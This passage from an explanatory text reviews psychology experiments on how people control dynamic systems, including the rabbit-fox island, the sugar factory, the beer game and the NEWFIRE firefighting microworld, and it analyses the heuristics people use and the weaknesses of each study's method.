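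A simple rule that works is to order 50 foxes every year. If there are fewer than 900 rabbits, the foxes don't get enough food to keep up their numbers and fall slightly below 50 during the year, which lets the rabbits increase. The participant then tops the foxes back up to 50. Under this rule the rabbits rise from 500 to about 800 in ten years, 885 in twenty and 898 by the end of the game. A participant can get there faster by starting with 40 foxes, ordering 47 in the second year and 50 from then on, which brings the rabbits to about 895 after two years.

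People can find the number 50 without algebra, because the screen shows how many rabbits were born and eaten during the year. With 40 foxes at the start, about 1,226 rabbits are born and 946 are eaten in the first year. There are about 38.6 foxes on average that year, so it would take 38.6 × 1,226/946, or about 50, to eat as many rabbits as are born. One engineering student repeated this kind of calculation and noticed that the answer was always 50.

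Jensen tested three groups of students. The first studied subjects such as psychology, history and French. The second studied engineering and had taken at least one course in control theory. The third had gone beyond the introductory level in system dynamics, the study of stocks, flows and feedback.

| Group | Students | Balanced the island | Calculated both 50 and 900 | Calculated both and balanced the island |
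|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant training | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Control engineering | 22 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| System dynamics | 15 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

All but one of the students who calculated the balance point reached it. The one exception may not count, because Jensen suspected that this student wrote down the solution after the session or got it from a friend. Of the 40 students who didn't calculate it, 18 succeeded, nearly all by trial and error. Writing down balance equations that were wrong or only partly right helped little. Six engineering students did this, and three of them balanced the island, the same success rate as for everyone else.

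Training did change what the students tried. Eight of the 22 engineers set up balance equations, and 12 of the 15 system dynamics students began a diagram of the stocks and flows, seven of them correctly. Only one student in the untrained group attempted an equation. So the trained students often recognised the type of problem but failed to carry out the solution.

These numbers don't show that training makes no difference. With 5 successes out of 10, the true success rate for similar students could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The testing conditions also differed. Jensen tested the untrained students one at a time, the engineers in groups of three to eight, and all the system dynamics students together in one room. The untrained students and half the engineers also received an extra description of the system without numbers, although it made almost no difference among the engineers.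 The trained students may also have lost time by thinking first. The system dynamics students completed 3.6 games on average and the untrained students 4.1, which matters when most people rely on trial and error.

An earlier experiment by Jensen and Brehmer gives a stronger reason to doubt that people reason their way to a balance. They removed the four-sentence description, which contains everything needed to solve the problem, and participants knew only that the island had rabbits and foxes. About half still succeeded, and having the description made no measurable difference.

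Jensen and Brehmer (2003), in *Understanding and control of a simple dynamic system*, compared the strategies of 15 psychology students with ideal ones. They attributed much of the difficulty to poor indirect reasoning, which the task requires because students can change the number of rabbits only through the foxes, and to thinking in separate time steps instead of continuous time. Someone who calculates the first year in a single step gets 1,000 births and 800 deaths, and expects 700 rabbits. The program gives about 780, because rabbits born in spring have offspring of their own by autumn. In Jensen's later study, four students tried to calculate what would happen next, and all four failed.

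### Reindeer, fish and carbon dioxide

The Norwegian researcher Erling Moxnes has used tasks with the same structure as the invented island ecosystem to study the overuse of natural resources. In one, the participant chooses the size of a reindeer herd that feeds on slow-growing lichen. The lichen is the stock, its growth is the inflow and grazing is the outflow. Suppose that 100 tonnes of lichen grow each year and the herd eats 130. If the herder cuts the herd by a tenth, the remaining animals still eat 117 tonnes, so the lichen keeps shrinking even though the herder might expect it to recover. Badly overgrazed lichen also grows more slowly, so a cut that would have been enough last year may be too small this year. The remedy is to cut the herd sharply, wait for the lichen to recover, and then let the herd grow back.

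In a related task, Moxnes put participants in charge of a previously unexploited fish stock. Strohhecker reports that 74% of them bought too many boats. The participants had the fish to themselves, so competition can't explain the result. People often blame overfishing on competition because each crew gains from a catch that leaves fewer fish for everyone.

Practice seems to carry over between such tasks. In an earlier study, Jensen found that people who had first worked on the task with rabbits and foxes did better on the one with reindeer. This suggests that trial and error on the island teaches people more than the number 50.

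Climate microworlds raise the same question about practice. In the paper version of the climate task, people see the amount of carbon dioxide in the air levelling off by 2100 and draw the emissions and absorption that would produce this. Since the amount stays constant only when the two are equal, the lines have to meet. People often draw emissions that level off well above absorption, which would make carbon dioxide keep rising.

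Kumar and Dutt (2018), in *Experience in a Climate Microworld*, let students practise on a simulation before taking the paper test. In the simulation, students set emissions and absorption every five years and tried to keep a tank at a target level as it filled or drained. In the first experiment, with 100 students, those who had practised made fewer errors on paper than those who had spent the time on an unrelated task. Practice with simulations of blood glucose or room temperature reduced errors about as much as practice with differently shaped climate problems, which suggests that the students learned something about stocks in general. In a second experiment, with 90 students, it made no clear difference whether they practised on easy or difficult problems. In a third, with 60, having the simulation available during the paper test also reduced errors.

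In those simulations the participant's task is to stabilise the climate. Sewell, Rayner and colleagues (2017), in *Causal knowledge promotes behavioral self-regulation*, gave people the goal of doubling the size of an economy over more than 200 yearly decisions. Each year the participant sets a growth target R. Growth produces emissions, emissions accumulate, and the temperature T rises after a delay. The economy E then changes by

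R − α·T·E

where α is the strength of the damage from warming. A high target works well for many years. But growth stops when the damage, α·T·E, reaches the target, and an economy twice as large reaches that point at half the warming. After enough warming no permitted target produces growth, and because the temperature responds slowly, a participant who waits for the damage to appear may already be too late.

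Participants who learned beforehand how the economy, emissions and warming affect one another came close to the best possible performance and avoided dangerous warming. The benefit lasted through the whole series of decisions. On Jensen's island, a complete description did not help. One likely reason is that the island requires two exact numbers, whereas the climate participants needed only the general lesson that fast growth now would harm them later. Trial and error is also a better substitute for knowledge on the island, because participants who fail can start again. In a single long climate simulation, participants who overheat the planet learn what went wrong too late to correct it.

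### People who have had practice

Most participants in these experiments were students meeting the task for the first time. They spent about ten minutes on the department store task and about an hour at most on the island task. Jensen deliberately chose unrealistic numbers, such as rabbits with only two offspring a year, so that nobody could succeed by relying on intuition about animals. These conditions are sensible for testing whether people can reason from a description, but the results are a poor guide to how well a gamekeeper manages a wood.

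The paper tasks also remove the view of the stock that a practised controller normally has. A person running a bath can see the water level, so they don't have to infer it from graphs of the tap and the drain, and they can turn off the tap at the right height without any concept of accumulation. Similarly, in Holt and Osman's example of the sugar factory, people kept control without being able to explain how. A failure on the department-store graph is therefore weak evidence about whether someone can control a stock that they can see and have adjusted hundreds of times. It is better evidence about people who have to act on flows alone, or whose stock responds so slowly that they will never get a second attempt.

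## Experiments on delay and oscillation

Rabbit and fox populations oscillate because each affects the other, but much simpler systems can oscillate too. One kind has a single output that depends on its own previous value, and another has a single stock that responds late to the person controlling it. Psychologists have built tasks around both kinds of system. The best way to control several of these systems is easy to calculate, which makes them useful for finding out which formal features make a system hard for people.

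### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied how well people could control a simulated system and how well they could answer questions about it. In their best-known task, the participant runs a sugar factory. Each turn, the participant hires between 100 and 1,200 workers, and the factory produces between 1,000 and 12,000 tons of sugar. If W is the workforce in hundreds and P is the output in thousands of tons, then

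P(t) = 2·W(t) − P(t−1) + noise

where the noise is −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability. The participants don't see this equation. They usually start at an output of 6 and have to reach 9 and stay there.

Ignoring the noise, a workforce of 9 (900 workers) keeps output at 9 once it is there, because 2·9 − 9 = 9. But if output starts at 6 and the manager keeps the workforce at 9, output goes to 12, then 6, then 12 again. Each shortfall becomes an equally large excess on the next turn, so waiting doesn't help.

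The solution is to set the workforce halfway between the present output and the target. If the output is 5 and the target is 9, the manager chooses 7 (700 workers), and the next output is 2 × 7 − 5 = 9. The output is then at the target, so the manager keeps 900 workers and adjusts only when the noise moves the output.

Experimenters normally count an output within 1,000 tons of the target as a hit. If the last output was odd, the manager can use the halfway rule to aim at exactly 9, and the noise can't cause a miss. If it was even, the halfway point lies between two permitted workforces, so the manager has to aim at 8 or 10, and the noise causes a miss one time in three. The halfway rule therefore averages about 25 hits in 30 turns, and no other rule does better.

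People score far lower. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, gave the task to 38 students in Bonn, who averaged 7.6 hits in their first 30 turns and about 9.1 in the next 30. The researchers also simulated 5,000 players who hired 900 workers every turn and averaged 10.3 hits. The comparison is rough, because the students all faced the same sequence of noise and the simulated players did not. Still, the typical student seems to have gained nothing by adjusting the workforce. Luck also matters a great deal, since the simulated players all did the same thing and their scores ranged from 0 to 29.

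People's scores depend on the target. In *Outcome Evaluation and Procedural Knowledge in Implicit Learning*, Fum and Stocco (2003) report an average of 10.6 hits in the first block of turns when the target was 3,000 tons and 7.3 when it was 9,000, although the halfway rule works equally well for both. Fum and Stocco, who also built a computer model of the task, think people use simple strategies, such as repeating their last choice, that happen to succeed more often at the lower target. The limits on output probably contribute. Output can't fall below 1, so a constant workforce of 3 makes it swing between 1 and 5, at most 2 from the target. With a constant workforce of 9, it can be 3 away.

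### Controlling the factory and describing it

Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people better at controlling such systems but no better at answering questions about them. Verbal instruction did improve their answers. People who controlled the factory well tended to answer slightly worse, with an average correlation of −0.31 between the two scores across ten experimental conditions. Some psychologists concluded that people have two ways of learning that interfere with each other, one deliberate and one *implicit*, meaning that it produces knowledge they can use but not put into words.

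Buchner and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation. The questions were a sample of the 144 possible combinations of present output and next workforce. A participant might be asked, for example, what happens if the output is 6,000 tons and the manager hires 900 workers, and the answer is 12,000 tons. Someone who keeps the output near 9,000 tons rarely sees that combination, whereas someone who controls the factory badly sees many combinations and so learns more of the answers.

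Their experiment partly supported this. In the second block, students who hit the target more often had seen fewer different combinations (a correlation of −0.40), and those who had seen more combinations answered more questions correctly (0.37). The correlation between hitting the target and answering correctly was only −0.10, which could easily be chance. A second experiment, with 81 students, went against the explanation. Students whose target changed in every block saw more combinations than the others (about 40 compared with 31) but answered fewer questions correctly. Buchner and colleagues suggest that these students saw too many combinations to remember any well.

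Some of the knowledge people used may also have been conscious but didn't help them answer the questions. Five of the 38 students in the first experiment wrote that it was important to keep about 900 workers. This rule is easy to state and works fairly well, but it doesn't help anyone predict what 300 workers will produce. The negative correlation is therefore poor evidence for a separate implicit system, although Buchner and colleagues note that their results don't explain other evidence for such a system.

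People seem to need to act in order to learn. Fum and Stocco describe an experiment by Berry in which some participants first watched the experimenter run the factory. When they took over, they did no better than complete beginners, and watching for two blocks instead of one didn't help.

### The cold store

Many systems respond late. In 1988 the German psychologists Reichert and Dörner asked people to control the temperature of a refrigerated store by hand. Andresen and Schmid, in *Transfer beim Umgang mit einem einfachen dynamischen System*, call the system simple because the participant adjusts one setting to bring one temperature to its target, and dynamic because the temperature also changes when nobody touches the setting. The effects of an adjustment appear late and are not proportional to time, as when a doctor adjusts a patient's blood sugar with insulin.

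An invented example shows how the delay makes the temperature oscillate. The store is at 10°C and should be at 4°C. Each turn the manager orders a correction of half the gap, which arrives three turns later. The thermometer reads 10 for the first three turns, so the manager orders 3 degrees of cooling three times. The temperature then goes to 7, 4, 1 and −0.5, because more cooling is already on its way when it reaches 4. Once the reading is below 4, the manager orders warming, which also arrives late, and the store later rises above 7.

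Dörner's participants typically overcorrected in this way. They reacted to the present temperature as if the control worked at once, turning it far down when the store was warm and far up when it was cold. Those who succeeded learned to make smaller changes and to wait for each to take effect before making the next. The remedy for the slow shower also works in the invented example: a manager who subtracts the corrections that have not yet taken effect orders cuts of 3 degrees, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, and the store cools to 4°C without overshooting.

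### The beer game

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, measured how fully people make this subtraction when they play the beer game, in which four players form a supply chain. Customers buy beer from a retailer, who orders from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Orders take time to travel up the chain and beer takes time to travel down it, so beer arrives at least three or four weeks after a player orders it, and later if the supplier has run out. Each week, a player is charged $0.50 for each case in stock and $1 for each case owed to a customer. The players try to minimize the team's total cost but may not talk to one another.

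Only the retailer sees customer demand, which is four cases a week at first and eight a week from week 5 until the end. This increase is the only disturbance to the system.

This single change produced large swings. Stocks fell, players ordered more, the beer arrived late and all at once, and orders collapsed. One swing took about 21 weeks. The swings grew along the chain, a pattern known as the *bullwhip effect*. Customers never bought more than eight cases a week, but orders at the factory peaked at an average of 32.

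Sterman described the players' decisions with a rule:

orders = L + a·(S* − S) + b·(Q* − Q)

or zero if the result is negative. The terms are as follows:

- L is the number of cases the player expects to lose from stock this week, which is a forecast of incoming orders. Ordering this many keeps the stock where it is.
- S is the present stock, minus any cases owed to customers, and S* is the stock the player wants. The number a is the fraction of the gap that the player orders each week.
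- Q is the pipeline, meaning everything the player has ordered but not yet received, and Q* is the pipeline the player wants. The number b is the strength of the player's reaction to that gap.

The ratio b/a measures how much weight the player gives a case in the pipeline compared with a case in stock. A player with a ratio of 1 weighs them equally, while one with a ratio of 0 ignores an order until it arrives.

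The fitted ratio averaged 0.34, and only five of the 44 players had a ratio above two-thirds. On average, the rule accounted for 71% of the variation in a player's orders. Players therefore ordered much as someone using the formula would, though they may not have calculated anything like it.

Suppose a factory is 20 cases short and beer takes three weeks to arrive. A manager who orders 65% of the shortage each week and ignores beer already on order will order 13 cases three times, or 39 in total. One factory manager's orders fitted this pattern. They rose to 50 cases a week, and the factory's stock later reached 69 cases. Another factory manager, whose distributor's orders also peaked at 50, took full account of the beer on order and ordered only 35% of the shortage each week. This manager's orders swung less than the distributor's.

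The teams' costs averaged ten times Sterman's benchmark, which was the lowest cost that the same rule could achieve with the same information if all four players used the best values of a and b. He did not compare the teams with the best possible play, which he considered too hard to compute. The best values of a and b were both 1, which means ordering the whole shortage at once but counting everything already on order. So the poor results came mainly from the weights people gave to the terms, not from the form of the rule.

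Sterman kept only 11 of 48 games because players had made too many bookkeeping errors in the others. Discarding those games probably didn't exaggerate the failure, since their costs tended to be slightly higher.

Afterwards, most players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them to draw what customers had bought, they usually drew a large rise followed by a fall, with peaks from 12 to 40 cases. Many said they needed better forecasts. But even with a perfect forecast, a player who ignored the pipeline could still have ordered the same beer several times.

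### Which features make a system harder

These tasks differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which feature causes the difficulty. Finding out requires changing one feature at a time.

Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, asked students at MIT to keep a simulated inventory near its target while sales varied randomly. Changing production was expensive, and it also affected sales. Diehl varied the strength of this side effect from −0.6 to +0.6 and its delay from zero to four turns, and told the students both values before each game. The score was the lowest achievable cost divided by the student's cost, so that 1 would be perfect. (A dash marks the combinations that don't exist, since an effect of zero has no delay.)

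| Delay of the side effect | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 2 turns | 0.45 | 0.67 | – | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 4 turns | 0.44 | 0.55 | – | 0.66 | 0.49 |

Students did best when production had no effect on sales and worst when the effect was strong in either direction. Delay made almost no difference. The average score across the four strengths was 0.55 with no delay, 0.55 with a two-turn delay and 0.53 with a four-turn delay.

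Delay may still harm performance. Diehl delayed only the side effect, whereas in the beer game the goods arrive late. The study also had only nine students, too few to detect a modest effect, and even the evidence on strength was weak when the side effect was positive. Diehl and Sterman later published a fuller study with the same kind of task, *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995), which researchers usually count among the studies where longer delays worsened performance.

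Hundertmark, Holt and colleagues, in *System structure and cognitive ability as predictors of performance* (2015), compared two possible predictors of how well people control a system, the number of variables and *self-feedback*, which is the effect of an output's last value on its next one. They asked 127 students to control eight simulated cell cultures, two of each of four types, by adding invented substances. Each student controlled one culture of each type normally and the other while also watching a stream of letters for repeats. Students had a minute and a half to explore each culture, then tried to hold it at one target and then another, for up to 20 turns each. In the equations, which leave out a small random term, X is an input, Y is an output and Y′ is the output's value on the previous turn.

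| System | Equations | Turns on target |
|---|---|---|
| Small, no self-feedback | Y = X − 2 | 69% |
| Small, with self-feedback | Y = 2·X − Y′ | 27% |
| Large, no self-feedback | Y₁ = 1.8·X₁ − 0.45·X₂; Y₂ = 0.8·X₂ + 0.45·X₁ | 24% |
| Large, with self-feedback | Y₁ = 1.8·X₁ − 0.45·X₂; Y₂ = 1.3·X₂ + 0.95·X₁ − Y₂′ | 9% |

The small system with self-feedback is the sugar factory. Self-feedback added only one term, but it made the small system about as hard as one with twice as many inputs and outputs. The effect size (generalised eta-squared, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.55 for system size and 0.52 for self-feedback. The two also interacted (0.19), because self-feedback lowered performance by more percentage points in the small system than in the large one.

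Part of the effect of size comes from the scoring, because a turn in a large system counted only if both outputs were on target. If students had controlled each output independently and as well as they controlled the small stable system, both would have been on target 48% of the time (0.69 × 0.69). The actual figure was 24%, which leaves roughly half of the drop from 69% to be explained by the larger system itself.

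Mental load had little effect on how often students were on target: 33% of the time without the letters and 31% with them, an effect size of 0.01. But they noticed only about a third of the repeated letters, so many may have largely ignored the second task. They also worked more slowly with the letters and tried fewer settings while exploring. The experiment therefore can't show how well people would do if they could neither slow down nor neglect the second task.

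Self-feedback also reduced the advantage of people who reason well. Scores on a test of *cognitive reflection*, the habit of checking a tempting answer before giving it, correlated at 0.45 with success in the small stable system but only 0.16 in the sugar factory. This is likely because people usually investigate a system by changing one input and seeing what happens, and that method fails when there is self-feedback. In the sugar factory, a workforce of 7 gives an output of 9 if the last output was 5, and an output of 5 if the last was 9, so someone who records only the workforce and the result will conclude that the factory is random.

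However, the sugar factory's self-feedback is so strong that a gap between output and target never shrinks if the manager just keeps the right workforce. If the last output counted half as much, a gap of 3 would become a gap of 1.5 on the other side of the target, then 0.75, and the same manager would soon be on target. Hundertmark and colleagues tested only the full-strength version, so their experiment doesn't show that self-feedback is hard for people in general. People may have trouble mainly with systems that don't settle when left alone.

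The features that hurt performance do not make these small systems formally hard. The halfway rule takes one addition and one division, and solving the larger of these systems takes only a little more algebra.

### Missing information and missing practice

People may fail at these tasks because they misperceive feedback in general, as Sterman argues, or because the experimenters withheld information or gave them too little practice.

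Missing information explains some of the failures. Players in the sugar factory task don't know the equation, and most players of the beer game don't know what customers are buying. But supplying it doesn't remove the problem. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player how likely each level of customer demand was, and orders still varied more the closer a player was to the factory. Knowing why a task is hard isn't enough either. *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002) reports that participants' explanations of their decisions showed they knew what made the task complex, but that they couldn't deal with it effectively.

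The strongest evidence comes from a task in which participants could see everything except future outside orders. In *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989), Sterman had 49 people, including students, economists and company presidents, manage a simulated industry that makes machines. They had no time limit, and the screen showed every quantity, including the pipeline. The industry uses its own machines, so ordering more capacity also increases demand. Outside orders rose once, from 450 to 500 units, and then stayed constant.

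The score was the average gap between demand and capacity. The best possible score was 19, and the participants averaged 591, or 432 without one extreme case. Only four brought the industry back into balance by the end. In 27 of the 49 cases, Sterman found no clear sign that the participant took the pipeline into account.

Many also aimed at the wrong capacity. A tenth of the machines wear out each period, so the capacity K has to satisfy

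K = 500 + 0.1·K

which gives about 556. One participant, after decades of excess capacity, let it fall to 510 and ordered 60 replacements. This raised demand to 560, and a second cycle of shortage and excess began. As on Jensen's island, finding the balance point takes one line of algebra, but people who watch only the present demand can miss it.

Sterman then ran the same ordering rule, with the participants' average weights, in a version where the industry's own orders no longer affected demand. The swings disappeared and the industry quickly recovered its balance. This result fits Gigerenzer's view at least as well as Sterman's. The rule was reasonable for a small firm, whose orders hardly affect its customers or suppliers, but it failed because the participants were running the whole industry. They did misperceive the feedback, but the same mistake would have done little harm in a simpler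 system.

These experiments are less informative about practice. A swing in the beer game takes about 21 weeks and the game stops after about 36, so most players see the full consequences of their decisions only once. Diehl's students, who played 13 games, improved. Practice also helped in the sugar factory task, even when the target changed between blocks. Fum and Stocco report that people who first practised with a target of 3,000 tons averaged 8.7 hits at 9,000 tons, compared with about 7 for beginners. Nobody in these experiments had experience comparable to that of someone who has run a cold store for years.

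Sterman accepts that practice can correct the error. People who are new to alcohol often drink too much because they don't allow for the drinks that have yet to take effect, and most learn to. The delay is short, the cause is fairly obvious, and the hangover is memorable. A manager who invests in new capacity, by contrast, may wait years for the result, can't see what competitors have on order, and may have changed jobs before the capacity opens.

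## Experiments on the rules of thumb people use

Sterman, Diehl and Jensen all judged their participants against a standard, such as the lowest achievable cost or a balanced island. Berndt Brehmer thought researchers should also find out what people do when they fall short of the standard. In 1992 he reviewed research on tasks in which decisions depend on one another, the situation changes by itself, and people must decide in real time. According to Bjurström and Bakken (2022), in *Dynamic Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Brehmer remarked that theories of the best decision were hard to find for such tasks. He proposed using microworlds to study how people's behaviour changes with features such as delay, complexity and the quality of feedback.

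Brehmer and Nählinder (2004), in *Achieving what cannot be done*, gave another reason to look for heuristics in dynamic tasks. Control theory and system dynamics are recent inventions, so it would be surprising if people's intuitions followed them. Psychologists already knew that people use heuristics for the kinds of choices that decision theory covers, and might find them in dynamic tasks too.

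Brehmer and Elg thought this should matter to anyone who builds computer models of systems that include people. If a modeller assumes that people follow a garbled version of the correct theory when they actually follow a different kind of rule, the model will predict the wrong behaviour.

Researchers need a standard for judging whether a rule works well. Brehmer's experiments compare the number of fire crews people send with the number the fire requires.

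### A forest of 324 squares

The experiments use NEWFIRE, a microworld that Leif Løvborg and Brehmer designed in 1991. The participant plays a fire chief and sees a map of 18 by 18 squares. Forest is green, burning squares are red, and burnt squares are black. Eight fire-fighting units usually start around a base in the middle. The participant moves a unit by clicking on it and then on its destination.

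Each firefighting unit moves one square per time step and needs one more time step to get ready when it arrives. Meanwhile, the fire spreads with the wind. A second unit in the same square doesn't put the fire out any faster, so the chief has to predict which squares will be burning when the units arrive and send one unit to each.

These travelling and extinguishing times are the time constants of the task. Experimenters can also add dead time or delay the units' reports. Brehmer studied all three kinds of delay in the 1980s, in work that includes *Feedback Delays and Control in Complex Dynamic Systems* (1989). According to Brehmer and Nählinder's summary, people coped with the time constants because they quickly learned to respond "rapidly and massively" to a fire, but they had considerable trouble with dead time and delayed reports. This may be because people can see the units moving slowly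 across the map but have to infer that an order is still waiting to be carried out or that a report is out of date.

Those results did not show what people had learned. They might have appeared to cope by matching the number of units to the size the fire would reach, or just by sending every unit they had as fast as they could.

### Moving before the fire starts

Brehmer and Nählinder first had ten students each work through 28 scenarios. In eight of them, a fire started one or two squares from the nearest unit, and a single unit sent straight there could put it out. In another eight, the fire started five or six squares away. Four squares would be burning by the time help arrived from the base, so the chief needed four units. The other 12 scenarios, seven of which had two fires, were meant to keep the students from guessing what would come next.

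After a fire began, the students sent an average of 3.2 units to the close fires and 4.2 to the distant ones. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but they sent about two units too many to the close fires. They lost one square to each close fire, which is the minimum, and 5.7 squares to each distant fire. With the correct response from the base, they would have lost four.

The students had also avoided the problem by moving nearly all their units away from the base in the 40 seconds before the fire started. The researchers suspected that the students were trying to make all fires alike, so they could respond to each one the same way.

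In a second experiment, the researchers told 40 other students not to move any units until a fire had started. In the first time unit after a fire began, these students sent as many units to close fires as to distant ones. The average number sent rose from 1.6 early in the session to 2.5 at the end. The more successful students sent more units at once than the less successful ones, but they didn't distinguish between close and distant fires any better. Responding rapidly and massively therefore seems to have been a general rule that some students followed more fully than others.

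The fire reached the base, which ended the scenario, much more often in the second experiment. Brehmer and Nählinder attributed this to the ban on moving units early, but the two experiments differed in several other ways.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 | 40 |
| Could move units before a fire | Yes | No |
| Length of a time unit | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
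| Running cost on the screen | No | Yes |
| Scenarios with two fires | 25% | 35% |
| Scenarios in which the fire reached the base | 0.7% | 11% |
| Average squares lost in the last block | 2 | 38 or 34 |

The length of a time unit may matter most. Since the fire and the firefighting units both move by time units, students in the second experiment had half as long to think and click while the fire spread by the same amount. The researchers considered ten seconds ample, but students who sent an average of 2.5 firefighting units in that time were sending one every four seconds, so some may have wanted to send four and run out of time. Running out of time could hide a difference between close and distant fires, although it wouldn't explain why the close fires got more than one firefighting unit.

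The second group also had a reason to use fewer units. They had instructions to keep costs low, which listed the cost of each activity, and they saw a running total on the screen during each scenario. The first group heard nothing about money, so for them a spare unit was wasteful only if a second fire broke out.

The paper reports that two-fire scenarios, which are harder, were more common in the first experiment (43%) than in the second (35%). The 43% seems to count all 12 of the extra scenarios as two-fire scenarios, but by the paper's description only seven of them were. Counting only those seven gives 25%, so the second group had the harder mix.

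The number of squares lost is also less informative than it looks. The paper gives the second group's average for the last block as 38 in one place and 34 in another. More importantly, the researchers left out scenarios in which the fire reached the base in the first experiment, but counted all 324 squares as lost in such scenarios in the second. The 84 bases lost in the second experiment alone add 34 squares to the experiment's overall average, so the number of squares lost and the number of bases lost largely reflect the same failures.

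Moving early can't have helped the first group much either. The fire started after two time units, so a firefighting unit could have moved at most two squares by then and would still have been three or four squares from a distant fire. The students also lost more squares to distant fires than a chief who waited at the base and then gave the right orders. The experiments show that people preposition units when they can and send too many to small fires, but they are weak evidence that prepositioning caused the difference in lost bases.

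The students in Brehmer and Nählinder's experiment understood that a fire grows while help is on its way, and acted on it, but they didn't work out how much it would grow. Brehmer and Nählinder suggest that people may fail at other dynamic tasks because they can't handle the quantities, not because they misunderstand the dynamics, and recommend measuring the two separately. They also admit that the students may have been able to learn the exact numbers but didn't bother. Sending too many units still put the fire out, so a student who was satisficing in Simon's sense had little reason to do better.

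### "Better safe than sorry"

Brehmer and Elg looked for a more general rule, which the psychologist James Reason had called *frequency gambling*. Under this rule, someone who can't work out what a situation requires does whatever has worked most often before. Brehmer had heard fire chiefs say that most fires are alike and need little thought, but that a few, about 5% by some chiefs' estimates, are very difficult. A chief who gambled on frequency would do well on the common fires without ever learning the time constants.

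A gambler can use frequencies in two ways. If 80% of past fires needed two units, a *maximizer* always sends two, while a *matcher* sends two 80% of the time and one 20% of the time. Matching is less accurate but common in prediction experiments.

The researchers gave 46 students at Uppsala University 60 practice fires each. Every fire needed either one or two units, and the students could send no more than two. For one group, 80% of the fires needed two units, and for the other group, 80% needed one. The wind and the positions of the units varied, so the students had to judge each fire from the map. As soon as they had given their orders, the program displayed "good" if the orders matched the best possible ones. Otherwise, the students had to watch the correct solution. The students then fought 30 test fires without feedback, half of which needed one unit and half two.

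The table shows how often the students sent two units during the test, and how often they would have if they had learned the time constants perfectly or relied only on frequency.

| Practice fires | Test fire needs | Sent two units | Perfect learning | Matching | Maximizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly two-unit | Two units | 92% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Mostly two-unit | One unit | 49% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
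| Mostly one-unit | Two units | 73% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Mostly one-unit | One unit | 16% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Neither form of frequency gambling fits these results. A student who relied only on frequency would have treated both kinds of test fire the same way, but both groups sent two units much more often when the fire needed them.

Brehmer and Elg inferred a rule of "better safe than sorry" from how the students handled the kind of fire they had rarely seen. Students who had mostly practised on one-unit fires still sent two units to 73% of the two-unit fires, while those who had mostly practised on two-unit fires sent one unit to only 51% of the one-unit fires. Both groups seem to have favoured two units when in doubt, which makes sense because two units can always put out a one-unit fire, whereas one unit loses control of a two-unit fire. The program didn't reward this caution, since it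 withheld the word "good" from students who sent one unit too many as well as from those who sent too few.

However, the students' practice mattered at least as much as their caution. They sent two units to the same one-unit fires in 49% of cases after one mix of practice fires, but in 16% after a mix of mostly one-unit fires. The students who practised on the second mix sent too few units to two-unit fires more often (27%) than they sent too many to one-unit fires, and cautious people would do the opposite.

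A simpler account is that the students could judge the fires fairly well, and that practice changed how readily they sent the second unit. They were more likely to send two units to a two-unit fire than to a one-unit fire, by 43 percentage points in one group and 57 in the other, so the two groups distinguished the fires about equally well. They sent the right number of units to just over 70% and nearly 80% of the fires, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. When they were unsure, they leaned towards the number that had usually been right, with some extra caution. Relying on past experience in this way is sensible, because if four in five fires need two units, an ambiguous fire probably does too. The effect of the practice mix is also useful for testing computer models of how people learn from past cases.

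Brehmer and Elg acknowledge that their students partly learned the time constants, which is a better result than the earlier experiments found. The task was easier in some ways, since the students chose between only two numbers and saw the correct solution after every mistake. They also made all their decisions when a fire began and never had to recover from a bad start.

### Why the rules work, and what they cost

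Prepositioning changes the task. A chief whose units all wait at the base has to estimate how much each fire will grow during a short or long journey. If the chief spreads the units out, the longest journeys become shorter and the fires become more alike. Errors in the estimate then matter less because the fires have less time to grow. American rules on where fire stations must be located work in the same way.

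Sending too many units leaves the journeys as they are but makes an exact estimate unnecessary. Suppose that a spare unit costs c, that losing control of the fire costs L, and that the second unit will turn out to be needed with probability p. Sending it is worthwhile whenever

p·L > c

If losing control is 20 times as bad as sending a spare unit, the chief should send the second unit whenever there is more than a 5% chance of needing it. The chief doesn't have to know whether the chance is 30% or 70%, because the decision is the same.

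Both rules cost more than exact timing would. In the second experiment of 2004, a unit at the base cost nothing, a moving unit cost 2 money units per time unit, and a unit waiting for a fire to arrive cost 1. A spare unit sent five squares away therefore cost 10 before it did anything. Units sent out as spares may also be unavailable when a second fire starts. In the same experiment, students who faced two fires in half their scenarios did worse than those who faced two fires in a fifth of theirs. Brehmer and Nählinder thought the extra fires were the likely reason, although the conditions also differed in other ways.

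A massive response would be a poor rule for the beer game or the cold store. Too much beer fills the warehouse, and too much cooling takes the temperature below its target, so the manager has to correct the overshoot. Sending too many crews to a fire creates no such opposite error. The rule suits systems in which an excess only adds expense and delay does the most harm when the response is too small.

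Another way to avoid a delay is to let the people at the scene decide. Bjurström and Bakken report that in several of Brehmer's later simulations, firefighters worked more efficiently without specific orders from a commander. One reason may be that a crew can see its own fire, while a commander has to wait for reports.

### Juggling six tasks

People don't always find a simple rule when one exists. Shakib Shakeri's microworld Tardast (Persian for "juggler") shows six vertical bars, each standing for a task. Each bar falls steadily unless the operator presses the button beneath it, which makes it rise. The operator can press only one button at a time. The bars may differ in how fast they fall and rise and in how much they count towards the score. A bar that reaches zero counts as minus 20%. Nobody can keep all six bars high, so a good operator has to neglect some of them.

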